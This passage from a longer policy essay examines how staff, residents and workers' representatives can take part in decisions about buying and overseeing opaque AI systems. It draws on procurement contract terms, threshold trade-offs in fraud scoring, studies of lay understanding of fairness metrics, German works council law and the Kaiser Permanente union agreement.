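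City employees told Johnson and colleagues about similar refusals. Vendors would not break down accuracy by demographic group or say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Some vendors volunteered little, and one city bought a chatbot without anyone discussing the risk that it would invent answers. Another privacy specialist's city asked for a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely predictions track real outcomes, but the specialist did not know what value would be good enough. Staff at the agencies that Kawakami and colleagues studied felt that their contracts discouraged vendors from being open.

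Some vendors were helpful. One was frank about where its autonomous drones performed badly, and the city changed its policy to keep them out of those environments. With less helpful vendors, a lot depended on whether the reviewer could refuse the purchase. One IT director did so when a vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary", because city policy made the AI review compulsory and made no exception for proprietary information. Reviewers elsewhere lacked this power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. A frontline or public member of a panel would face the same problem, so a rule disqualifying bids that lack test results might help them more than training in statistics.

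### Terms that make participation possible

A buyer usually has the most leverage before signing, so the contract has to secure what staff and affected people will need later. Four rights matter most.

The first is the right to test. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, has written a contract clause for large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time. Without such terms, a buyer may not be able to get a tool tested. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps draft disaster plans, because a new contract would have taken too long. After the purchase, it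 could not require the vendor to test the tool. A useful right for the housing office would let coordinators run cases they choose and see the results.

The city also needs the right to publish what it finds. Otherwise a tenants' association might never learn that the software ranks badly worded requests too low. FEMA faced a related restriction with a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. It had not obtained certain data rights, so it could not share the system's output with federal and state partners. A publication clause can protect real trade secrets and still let the buyer release its own test results.

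Vendors change their models, so a trial's results may soon be out of date. The GSA clause gives contractors seven calendar days to report a material change that makes a model materially more biased, weakens its safeguards, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. The clause doesn't cover a change that improves average performance but alters whose repair comes first. The housing office could ask for notice of every new version and have coordinators rerun the same trial cases each time. The GSA clause applies only to language models, so it would not cover a fraud score like Rotterdam's, which was built from decision trees.

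Finally, the buyer has to be able to leave a vendor. Johnson and colleagues heard from employees who struggled to do so, and an objection to a system has little effect if the city can't afford to act on it. OMB's 2025 guidance tells agencies to seek data and models that they can move to another supplier. Leaving can still be expensive. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the GSA clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down at 25 per cent of the affected order.

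A contract can also require vendors to involve the public. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) proposes clauses that require vendors to hold public consultations or design sessions with residents. Amsterdam asks vendors to show how they will engage citizens throughout a project, under a purchasing strategy that was still being tested when that paper appeared. But a vendor has a commercial interest in whom it invites and what it reports. A city could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the participants itself and requiring the vendor only to attend, answer questions and pay for the sessions.

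### After the contract is signed

AI systems need continued checking, and the cities disagreed about who should do it. Seven of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed thought that monitoring and audits were the vendor's job. But vendors often provided no evaluations after deployment, and they have little reason to report bad results. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked. The vendor supplied neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one, so staff developed their own measures. Another city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

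The researchers think that government employees should do most of this work because they are better placed to represent residents, although many cities lack the staff. Some of it needs no technical training. For example, a coordinator can note each time the software ranks a burst pipe below a dripping tap. This helps only if she has time to do it and someone reads the notes before the contract comes up for renewal.

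FEMA had no such record for its damage-assessment system. Officials noticed that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions that looked different from its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, and GAO warned that other FEMA staff using the contract might not benefit from what their colleagues had learned. By February 2026 the agency had retired the system. If the rules had required users to report in writing before any renewal, the people approving it would at least have known about the problem.

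### Systems that arrive without a panel

Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI tools never go through a formal competition like the one for the housing office's software. Below a price set by the city, employees can buy what they like with a government purchasing card. Free and donated tools can also escape review. A city may also "piggyback" on a contract another government negotiated, often without adding its own terms. In one of the seven cities, an employee said the city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said it had.

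Cost thresholds save scrutiny for the purchases that could waste the most money. Requiring a full competition for every subscription would be unreasonable. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years. But the price of an AI tool has little to do with the harm it can cause. One city employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information or confidential government business to the vendor.

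Cities can sort tools by use instead. One of the seven sent anything involving a vendor through central review, including donations. In another, staff approved low-risk tools quickly and saved their time for those that could affect people's rights or safety. Some cities already had surveillance ordinances requiring public oversight of certain technologies. Such a rule would send the housing office's software to a panel even if the vendor gave it away.

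AI that vendors add to software an organisation already owns is harder to catch, because there may be no new purchase. Six of the city employees described struggling to disable AI features in software that their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. GSA itself acquired maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot it had not asked for. Brian Fending, a consultant quoted by TechTarget, said that most companies let individual product owners switch AI features on without defining who is qualified to authorise them.

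State and local officials have largely stopped asking vendors whether a product contains AI. Speakers at a panel reported in StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) advised governments to assume that every cloud service does. An off switch is still worth requesting, but some products can only turn AI on or off for everyone, while others let each agency choose. Georgia's contracts require vendors to disclose whether and how they use AI. GovRAMP, which vets the security of cloud products for state and local governments, notifies participating agencies when generative AI is added to the part of a product that handles their data.

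Federal rules have begun to cover these additions. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), since rescinded, exempted common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. The 2026 GSA clause covers document and productivity tools if a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It also overrides conflicting terms that users accept by clicking through a vendor's screens, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

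These disclosures and notices go to the government as the customer, and may not get past a contracting or IT office. So the repair coordinators could still find that their existing software had started ranking requests. To give the coordinators a say, the city would have to keep new features off by default, where the product allows it, until the people who would work with those features had tried them.

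## What non-experts can judge without seeing inside the model

A good contract lets the housing office's coordinators and tenants see test results and run their own trials. Part of judging this evidence takes statistical training. But many of the questions that should decide whether to use an opaque system are about its purpose and its effects on people, and people can answer those without looking inside the model.

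### Technical questions and value questions

A specialist might report that a fraud model found 90 per cent of the real cases in a test. That figure means little if information about the test cases leaked into the training data. For example, if the same family has records in both sets, the model may recognise the family rather than detect fraud. The figure is also less certain if the test was small. If the model found 45 of 50 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 79 and 96 per cent. A lay panel should leave these checks to a specialist, preferably one who did not build the model. The specialist may still need help from a caseworker, who might know that one family often has several case numbers.

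Non-experts can help judge whether an organisation has picked the right problem, which statistics cannot settle. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that people who take part in design should explore options without AI, to find out which needs call for it. In one of Gautam's examples, from Danish health care, an AI system required clinicians to record patient data in a new way, although their existing records served them well enough. The clinicians invented workarounds. A clinician could have pointed out that the existing records were adequate before anyone trained a model, but people rarely get the chance. Gautam notes that only ten of the 80 participatory projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose.

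Non-experts can also judge which errors are worse. In the experiments for *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system that detects people in images. They gave it around 95 when it found everyone, but around 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. They generally minded less if the system stopped detecting someone very briefly, a distinction that a count of misses would not have captured.

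Third, non-experts can decide what evidence would make the organisation stop using a system. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before realising that it had wrongly flagged over 90 per cent of its cases. People who didn't understand MiDAS could still have decided in advance that the agency would suspend it if, say, half of a checked sample of its accusations turned out to be false. A specialist could then have worked out how large the sample had to be.

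*AI-Ready* (2024), an evaluation guide for health and human services agencies from the Center for Public Sector AI and US Digital Response, has a section on defining success and failure. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025) recommended piloting a tool in one part of the organisation, with criteria for judging it and feedback from employees, and then deciding whether to "adopt, refine, or abandon" it. It helps to write the criteria down before the pilot starts, because people who have spent money and effort on a tool may be tempted to call whatever it achieved a success.

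Questions about values can be hard to spot once someone has turned them into a formula. Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023) argue in *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* that research on fair machine learning often reduces broad questions of justice to a single measure. They propose sorting concepts into operational, epistemic and normative groups, so that researchers notice when they have neglected one of the groups. A panel could similarly mark which items on its agenda need a calculation and which need a decision about what matters.

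### The Situate AI Guidebook

The Situate AI Guidebook gives agencies such an agenda, with 132 questions for staff to discuss before their agency builds or adopts a tool. Kawakami and colleagues, who also conducted the interviews at American agencies for *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, developed it over eight months in 2022 and 2023. They worked with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline decision-makers and 11 community advocates. They could reach only a few frontline staff through the four agencies involved, so they also recruited social work students with field experience.

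To avoid steering people, the researchers first asked each participant to suggest questions on a blank online board. Only then did they show the questions that earlier participants had proposed and invite comments. They merged the results into four topics:

| Topic | Number of questions | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | If the tool did its job perfectly, what problems might it cause elsewhere? |
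| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the meaning of a recorded category changed over time? |
| Organisational governance | 24 | How does the team that will monitor the tool differ from the ideal one? |

Only 18 of the 132 questions are about data and modelling, and the guidebook assigns those to AI practitioners alone. That seems too narrow, because one of the 18 is whether "reunification" in child welfare records has always meant returning a child to a parent. Someone who has filled in those records for years could probably answer that faster than a data scientist.

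The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses the topics and whom to invite. The guidebook has 52 questions about goals, too many for one workshop, so it recommends 19 and leaves the rest optional. The facilitator notes disagreements and writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any remaining tasks and the main counter-arguments. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments. Kawakami and colleagues originally required everyone to agree before a project could go ahead, but participants told them this was impractical.

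One developer's story suggests that an early discussion might prevent wasted work. Leaders at an agency asked for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any, which they saw as "this cool thing we could do". The developer realised that it would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate. The guidebook has a question about the evidence that the problem exists and that technology could help with it. Anyone taking part in a discussion could have asked the leaders this question before a developer spent time on the idea.

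The current version of the guidebook is for agency staff and leaves out the people affected by the AI systems. Community advocates helped write the questions and wanted to join the workshops. They asked to be paid, to have more than one way to contribute, and to be told what happened afterwards. One frontline worker thought attendance should be compulsory, because volunteers might be unrepresentative. The same worker suggested that frontline staff meet separately first and submit their concerns in writing, since speaking up in front of managers could be daunting. The researchers acknowledge that the guidebook doesn't yet deal adequately with such differences in power.

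The guidebook also gives nobody a veto. The workshop produces a recommendation, and the report template has no question about what result would make the agency stop. The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, but the paper describes only how people designed it. The guidebook is therefore a good source of questions, but the paper provides no evidence that asking them changes decisions.

### Choosing between two thresholds

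One question in the design sessions was how an agency weighs false alarms against missed cases, given what each mistake does to the people affected. The following example shows how much of this question a lay panel can answer. Suppose a welfare office screens 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. A specialist has tested the same model at two thresholds, called settings A and B. The last column shows what would happen if the office flagged nobody.

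| | Setting A | Setting B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases found | 450 | 350 | 0 |
| Real cases missed | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 475 | 0 |
| Total flagged | 2,350 | 825 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 42% | – |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 93.75% | 95% |

Moving from B to A finds 100 more real cases and raises 1,425 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra case. The panel has to decide whether the extra cases justify the extra false alarms. Some members might accept them if a false alarm means a letter asking for a payslip, but many would not if it means a home visit and a suspended payment. If the 500 real cases were instead people with a treatable cancer and a false alarm meant a second blood test, the same panel could reasonably switch to A, even though the model's performance would be the same.

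The accuracy figures hide this choice. As in the child protection example, flagging nobody comes out best, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. To see what that assumes, let a missed case be *w* times as bad as a false alarm. The total harm is then:

harm = *w* × missed cases + false alarms

The total harm is 50*w* + 1,900 for A, 150*w* + 475 for B, and 500*w* for flagging nobody. B does less harm than flagging nobody once *w* exceeds about 1.4, and A does less harm than B once *w* exceeds 14.25. Ranking the options by accuracy means setting *w* to 1. Hardly anyone would choose that value for cancer, and people would disagree about it for fraud.

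Panel members only have to decide whether a missed case is more or less than 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Those who think it is five times as bad and those who think it is ten times as bad should both prefer B. If members still disagree, they can vote or ask the specialist to test a threshold between the two options.

The formula assumes that without the model the office would find no fraud, so a real panel also needs counts of what staff find now. The formula also leaves out workload. Setting A would require 2,350 investigations, which could delay payments for everyone if the office has few investigators. The panel should also ask who the false alarms affect. Members might accept 475 spread across the city but object if most were in one neighbourhood. A specialist has to produce that breakdown, but the panel should decide whether it is acceptable.

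### What lay readers understand

Such a panel works only if its members can understand the counts. Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,503 Americans surveyed in May 2025 said that generative AI does so at least sometimes. Interpreting an error rate is harder. Setting A seems careful when people hear that it clears four out of five honest claimants, but reckless when they hear that four out of five of the people it flags are honest. Both statements are true, and they sound almost identical.

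Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested how well people understand fairness measures, which compare a system's results for different groups. In their main study, 349 people read about a hiring manager who had to follow one of four rules. The simplest, demographic parity, requires men and women to receive job offers in proportion to their share of the applicants. Another requires that equal fractions of qualified men and qualified women be denied offers.

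The average score was 53 per cent, which is poor because most of the questions had only two possible answers, and guessing would get about half of those right. People with a university degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. Scores were 11 points lower on the rule about qualified applicants who miss out than on demographic parity, perhaps because participants wondered why anyone would turn down a qualified person.

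How well people thought they understood the rule was unrelated to their score, which should worry anyone who runs a panel. So should the finding that people who understood the rule better were slightly more likely to dislike it, because it means a panel that raises no objections may be confused rather than content. But this second correlation was weak, and the answers about the hardest rule were so inconsistent that the researchers kept only four of its nine questions. Participants also worked alone, for 16 minutes on average, with nobody to ask.

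People seem to manage better with more help. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, asked 18 people with no background in AI to choose fairness measures for a credit-rating model. Each person explored eight measures in an individual session, using an interactive tool that explained them, and then joined one of three teams to agree on a choice. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although researchers use it most. Seven people preferred a measure that compares applicants who are alike in relevant ways, such as employment or savings. One participant objected, as a statistician might have, that age affects both employment and credit history, so matching people on these could be unfair in itself.

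All three teams eventually combined measures. One got stuck for a time because it accepted only unanimous decisions, and in another a few members dominated the discussion. The study was small and involved only people in the position of loan applicants, with no bank staff or officials. Still, it suggests that low scores in a short online survey are a poor guide to what people can do when they have time, examples and a chance to work together.

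Clearer displays also help non-experts understand a system's errors. Specialists often report these errors in a confusion matrix, a table that compares a system's predictions with what really happened. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) redrew these tables for lay readers and found that showing the direction in which to read the data helped. They interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 to find out what confused them, according to *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), which adopted the two best designs, a flow chart and a bar chart. The 2022 work also found that totals, such as the number of real cases and the number of flags, made it much easier to compare two systems.

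*Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* (Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, 2019) notes that designers typically make displays of classification errors for experts who want to improve a classifier. Rotterdam's performance curve is one such display, and journalists had to take it to outside experts.

Written documentation is also often hard for non-experts to use. Developers may publish a model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses, pitfalls and evaluation. But Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) that transparency about AI tends to produce technical objects that the public finds hard to understand and cannot act on. They draw on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where people can use it. *Seeing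 Like a Toolkit* (2022), a review of AI ethics toolkits, recommends more support for engaging people from non-technical backgrounds.

These are arguments about design rather than tests on readers, and Shen and colleagues tested diagrams, not whole documents. So it is uncertain how much a panel's decisions would improve with better documentation. An organisation can at least test its own documents on readers. Judging by Saha and colleagues' results, asking readers whether they understand is nearly useless. Asking them to explain the rule in their own words worked much better, since those who did so correctly averaged 83 per cent on the other questions. The welfare office could ask two or three claimants to read its briefing and say what setting A would do to 100 honest people. If they can't say that it would raise 20 false alarms, the office should rewrite the briefing.

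### Whether people prefer accuracy to explanations

Surveys of what people want from AI offer less guidance than they seem to. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first study, participants rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in each of 20 uses, even if it performed accurately. The typical rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In a later study with 261 people, the average rating stayed above the midpoint whether the AI was 60 or 90 per cent accurate.

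The researchers then asked participants to choose a balance between accuracy and explainability, using a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines during a shortage. Other participants had cared most about explanations under these same conditions. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the effects of stakes and scarcity were extremely small.

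The slider presents an odd choice, because a completely inaccurate system is useless however well someone explains it. Nussberger and colleagues defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, and acknowledge that the word "mistakes" may have pushed people towards choosing accuracy. More importantly for a panel, the definition doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake, so a preference for accuracy on the slider doesn't show whether someone would choose setting A or setting B. Preferences also vary with context. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that two British citizens' juries favoured accuracy in health care but valued explainability at least as much in other fields.

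### Explanations, readable models and outcome tests

An organisation that wants people to be able to check an opaque system can test its results, replace it with a model simple enough to read, or have specialists explain its outputs. The choice affects who can check the system and what they can check.

Explanations of an opaque model's predictions usually come from a second program. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh et al., 2025) describes a common one, LIME, which builds a simple model that imitates the opaque one for cases close to a single prediction. LIME might attribute a claimant's high score mainly to her declared income. She can check whether the office recorded her income correctly, which is valuable, but not whether income was really the main reason for the score. A specialist can investigate that by changing the inputs and watching the output, although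 the simple model may still be wrong for other claimants.

Experts in the field where a model is used sometimes check the evidence when they can't see the model's reasons. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research on radiologists who went back to the CT scan when an AI model disagreed with them. A welfare claimant can check the evidence in her case only if the welfare office shows her the file.

Explanations can also affect trust regardless of how well a system performs. Nussberger and colleagues describe an experiment in which people avoided an AI joke recommender that seemed opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans. Presumably, then, a pleasing explanation could attract people to a bad system. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested 80 people with 50 questions each about the reasoning that AI systems write out, and concluded that readers misunderstand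 it. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite experiments in which a clear model did not improve its users' decisions. None of these findings shows trust rising while judgement stays the same in one group of people, but together they are a good reason not to treat a panel's confidence in an explanation as evidence that the system works.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to an opaque model, because it would then be the model itself. She also disputes the common belief that opaque models are more accurate, at least where the data consist of well-organised, meaningful facts. If a readable model added points for living in a poor neighbourhood, a caseworker could see that rule and object to it without knowing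 any statistics.

One objection to readable models is that they perform worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say they tend to, while Nussberger and colleagues say the loss in performance is common but not inevitable. The limit Suzuki and Wang proved rules out a readable substitute for a general-purpose chatbot, but probably not for a fraud score based on 15 facts. For a task that small, an organisation can build both a readable model and an opaque one and compare how many errors each makes.

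The other reply is that people can't learn how often a model is right just by reading it. The Dutch fraud scorecard was readable, yet nobody outside had validated its weights. The experiments with clear models also support this. People can object to a readable model's rules, but they still need test results to find out what those rules do.

Outcome testing means counting a system's errors on cases with known answers. It works for a readable model, an opaque one, or a chatbot whose vendor reveals nothing. A specialist has to choose a large enough sample and guard against leakage, where the model has already had access to the answers. Non-experts can contribute difficult cases, judge whether the recorded answers are right, and decide how many errors of each kind they will accept.

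Testing a system is difficult when the right answers are unknown. A welfare office knows the outcome only for people it has investigated, so a test on those records gives little evidence about how the system handles everyone else. Tests also go out of date, so staff need to keep sampling cases once the system is in use. Good average results also don't explain to a person why the office flagged her. Failing to give an explanation can be a legal problem too. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention a Dutch government system that courts ruled unlawful because its opacity denied people meaningful explanations.

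Outcome tests deserve the most weight in an adoption decision because they show what the system does to people and give a panel the error counts it needs. If a readable model has similar error counts to an opaque one, the readable model is the better choice because more people can challenge it. Explanations of an opaque model are most useful afterwards, to someone who needs to find a wrong fact in her file.

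### Who prepares the briefing

Under all three remedies, specialists prepare what lay people see. In the welfare example, someone chose to show settings A and B but not the thresholds between them. Someone also decided which of the 10,000 claims counted as fraud, including whether honest mistakes on a form did. The participants in Luo and colleagues' study negotiated freely, but only over eight measures that AI experts had selected from more than 20. A specialist who favours setting A can truthfully tell the panel that it clears four out of five honest claimants, without mentioning that four out of five of the people it flags are honest.

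A panel can make it harder for a briefing to mislead. It can ask for counts at five or six thresholds rather than two, and it can choose a second specialist, with a different employer, to read the briefing and write down what is missing. A second specialist costs money, and a small agency may find nobody suitable. The panel also has to take both specialists' word about leakage. But the second specialist would have the skill to notice a misleading briefing and no stake in the system's approval.

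## Unions and works councils

An organisation can usually choose whether to convene a lay panel and whether to follow its advice. Workers sometimes have a stronger position because a law or contract obliges their employer to deal with them. Their representatives can also build knowledge over several years, hire advisers, and raise objections that a single employee might be afraid to raise.

These obligations range from notice and consultation to co-decision, under which the employer must wait for the representatives' agreement or an arbiter's ruling. A duty to bargain in good faith falls between these, although American employers can often go ahead if the talks deadlock. If the two sides agree, they can put the terms in a binding contract, and workers can take a later breach to an arbitrator or a court.

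Suppose an insurance company wants software that scores call-centre staff on how they handle calls. A right to notice would let the staff ask questions, while a right to co-decision would let them delay the launch until the company promised, for example, never to discipline anyone because of a score alone.

### Co-decision in German law

Employees at a German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents union members and non-members alike. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001) gives councils four rights that matter for AI:

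| Section | When it applies | What the council gets |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | The council has to assess the use of AI | An outside expert |
| 87 | A technical device can monitor behaviour or performance | Co-decision on introducing and using it |
| 90 | The employer plans new working methods, including the use of AI | Information and consultation |
| 95 | The employer sets guidelines for selecting staff, with or without AI | Co-decision on the guidelines |

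Section 90 would require the insurer to tell the council about its plan early enough to consider the council's suggestions, but the insurer could still reject them.

Section 87 gives the council much more power. It covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", as quoted by the law firm Luther. Germany's Federal Labour Court reads this broadly. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), a device only has to be suitable for monitoring. Markgraf (2024), writing for another law firm, notes that the section even covers systems that collect performance data unintentionally or merely store it. So the insurer could not avoid the council by saying it had bought the software for training.

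This test works well for opaque systems because the council only has to show that the software can record how individual employees work. Nobody has to find out how the model arrives at a score, or whether the product contains a learned model.

The right is defensive. Noerr explains that the council has a say in the form monitoring takes once the employer decides to introduce it. The council could hold up the insurer's software, but it could not use section 87 to make the company hire more call handlers instead. The right also applies only if the employer can see the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company had no access to information about that use.

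Section 95 covers rules for choosing people. The law firm Covington (2026) gives the example of an AI tool that filters employees when a company decides whom to make redundant.

A lay panel may have nobody to pay for a second specialist, but a German works council can hire one at the employer's expense, as the CHRO Association, a group for senior personnel executives, reminds its members. Since 2021, section 80 has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council therefore doesn't have to prove that it needs help, but it must still agree with the employer on whom to hire and the fee.

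If the insurer and the council can't agree on the software, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on a neutral chair or ask the labour court to appoint one. The chair abstains from the first vote. If that vote is tied, the committee discusses the dispute again and the chair joins the second vote. With two members on each side, the chair would probably decide whether the insurer could use its software, and on what terms. The committee's decision replaces an agreement, although either side can ask a court to check whether the committee exceeded its discretion.

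In Germany, a conciliation committee can approve an AI system over the works council's objections. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) therefore overstates employee representatives' power a little when it says that they hold "a veto, not just a voice". But an employer that wants to avoid months of conciliation has a good reason to compromise.

The toolkit advises employers to write agreements for categories of AI use rather than for named products, because companies replace their tools. This avoids a new negotiation for every purchase, but it could let in a more intrusive product under an old agreement. The insurer's council could accept categories but ask for notice of each new product or version, and for the right to reopen talks if the software starts recording something new about staff.

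### How councils use their rights, and how employers avoid them

Managers and works councils can cooperate or come into conflict under the same law. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of managers at 440 German companies with works councils, and of council members at 233 of those companies. Some managers involved the council regularly and in detail. Where they did not, the two sides tended to fight over how long pilots should last, whether to involve outside experts, and how to handle performance monitoring and data.

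Deutsche Telekom's management and group works council have cooperated by signing several agreements on digital technology since 2016 and drawing up an AI manifesto to structure decisions about new systems. Few companies have done as much. Only four companies in the survey reported a dedicated AI agreement in 2024, and 31 did in 2025. More companies also had agreements on IT systems in general, which may cover some AI. Councils reported much better access to information and training on AI than a year earlier.

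*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (Doellgast, Kämpf and Langes, 2026) compares how works councils at three German information and communications technology companies tried to influence the adoption and use of AI tools, with the aim of identifying the conditions that help workers gain a say. The councils share an industry and a legal system, so the law alone is unlikely to explain differences between them. In a 2025 working paper for the International Labour Organization, Virginia Doellgast and other colleagues compared cases from several countries and found that negotiations over AI were more effective where employers could not easily escape them, where institutions supported collective representation, and where unions took an inclusive approach to solidarity.

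Companies in Germany can avoid negotiating with a works council by moving personnel work outside its jurisdiction. For *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), Kalff and Simbeck interviewed 14 people, surveyed 410 personnel managers, and held three group discussions with members of works councils and public-sector staff councils and their advisers. They found that some global companies move personnel work to affiliates or international service centres. A consultant who advises employee representatives said that companies increasingly do this to avoid negotiating over sensitive AI analytics. This is one person's impression, and the study did not count how often it happens.

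Companies can also play down the AI in a product. Vendors use the term "AI" to attract buyers, but a company may avoid it in front of a council that would ask questions. Participants in the group discussions often argued about what counted as AI, and some did not think that older tools for predicting staff turnover were "actual AI". The label should not affect the council's right under section 87, which depends on monitoring. But a council that hears only about a "planning tool" may not think to ask whether the tool records individual performance, or to request the expert that section 80 allows for AI.

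A vendor of shift-planning software avoids co-decision in a less troubling way. It uses only aggregated data to forecast patient or customer numbers, partly so that it never processes personal data. Workers lose the chance to negotiate over the software, but it doesn't track them.

A council could make the other forms of avoidance harder by negotiating a register of all software that processes staff data, whatever the company calls it and wherever the people running it are based. The register would still miss informal use of AI, which 183 of the 410 personnel managers in the survey reported, regardless of company policy.

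### Kaiser Permanente and the question of "inception"

American unions have no general right of co-decision, so their influence depends largely on bargaining. Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health insurer and hospital operator with more than 240,000 employees, has had a formal partnership with its unions since 1997. In August 2025 its negotiators agreed on terms for AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians, other professionals and service workers.

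Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, give an unusually close account of the talks. They sat in on the sessions and the unions' private meetings, but not management's. Kochan had earlier advised both sides to set up a joint group on AI and had given them a framework for involving workers, so the three were not complete outsiders. Kaiser and the Alliance could also comment on a draft of the report.

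Each side sent 17 representatives to the AI group, which met six times between May and August 2025 and spent more than 150 hours in talks. The negotiators used interest-based bargaining, in which both sides explain why they want something before working out terms. They heard from specialists, including Kaiser's own vice president for AI, who stressed the importance of defining a problem before choosing a solution.

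That advice raised the hardest question in the talks, which was whether workers should be involved from the "inception" of a system. The union representatives wanted to take part in defining the problem and comparing possible solutions. Managers agreed that early involvement could help, but some thought the earliest realistic point was when Kaiser began planning how to introduce a product. They cited confidentiality, the technical knowledge needed to judge products, and the number of units that make their own purchases.

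One manager warned that the word "inception" would lead to grievances. Ideas and pilots start in many places, so it would be hard to prove whether the unions had joined early enough. The objection is fair, but a contract could instead name an event that both sides can date. For example, Kaiser could promise to involve workers before anyone requests money for a system or asks vendors for proposals.

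One difficulty was that many people in the room did not know how Kaiser chose its technology. Few of the managers there made such decisions, and some union representatives wondered who did. When the unions asked for a list of the AI tools in use, managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. The unions also proposed joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers objected that those committees dealt with financial, confidential or specialised matters. The unions therefore had trouble finding out where decisions were made, apart from any trouble they had understanding the models.

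### What the Kaiser agreement gives workers

Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) leaves the dispute over inception largely unresolved. It promises to incorporate employees' input into a technology's life cycle, which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions. Workers are to contribute through a new national task force and Kaiser's existing workplace teams.

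The task force has five labour and five management members, who should include senior leaders and executives with experience in technology. It shares information about systems that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, discusses planned purchases, and makes recommendations on development and training. It can bring in outside experts, and either side can raise the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation or discipline.

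But nothing in the agreement lets the task force approve or stop a system. A German conciliation committee also has equal numbers from each side, but it has a neutral chair and its decisions are binding. Kaiser's executives can buy a product even if the task force objects. Kochan and colleagues therefore urge Kaiser to appoint the people who decide on technology investments to the task force, since they could at least act on what they hear.

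Kaiser's existing unit-based teams might give workers the early role that the unions wanted. In more than 3,500 of these teams, frontline workers and managers, often with doctors or dentists, meet regularly to improve their department's work. The agreement adds training in innovation and an improved database where teams can record ideas and other regions can find them. If a team noticed that nurses spend an hour a day copying notes and asked for a tool to do it, workers would have chosen the problem. But the negotiators did not settle how the teams and the task force would work together, and they left regional bodies to assign responsibility for reviewing and reporting ideas.

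The agreement covers monitoring in less detail. Kaiser "will inform the union, per local practice," of any new AI technology for monitoring productivity or performance, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period and does not require the union's consent. Disputes over this promise can only be handled through the procedures in local contracts, so the unions can't use the national agreement to enforce it.

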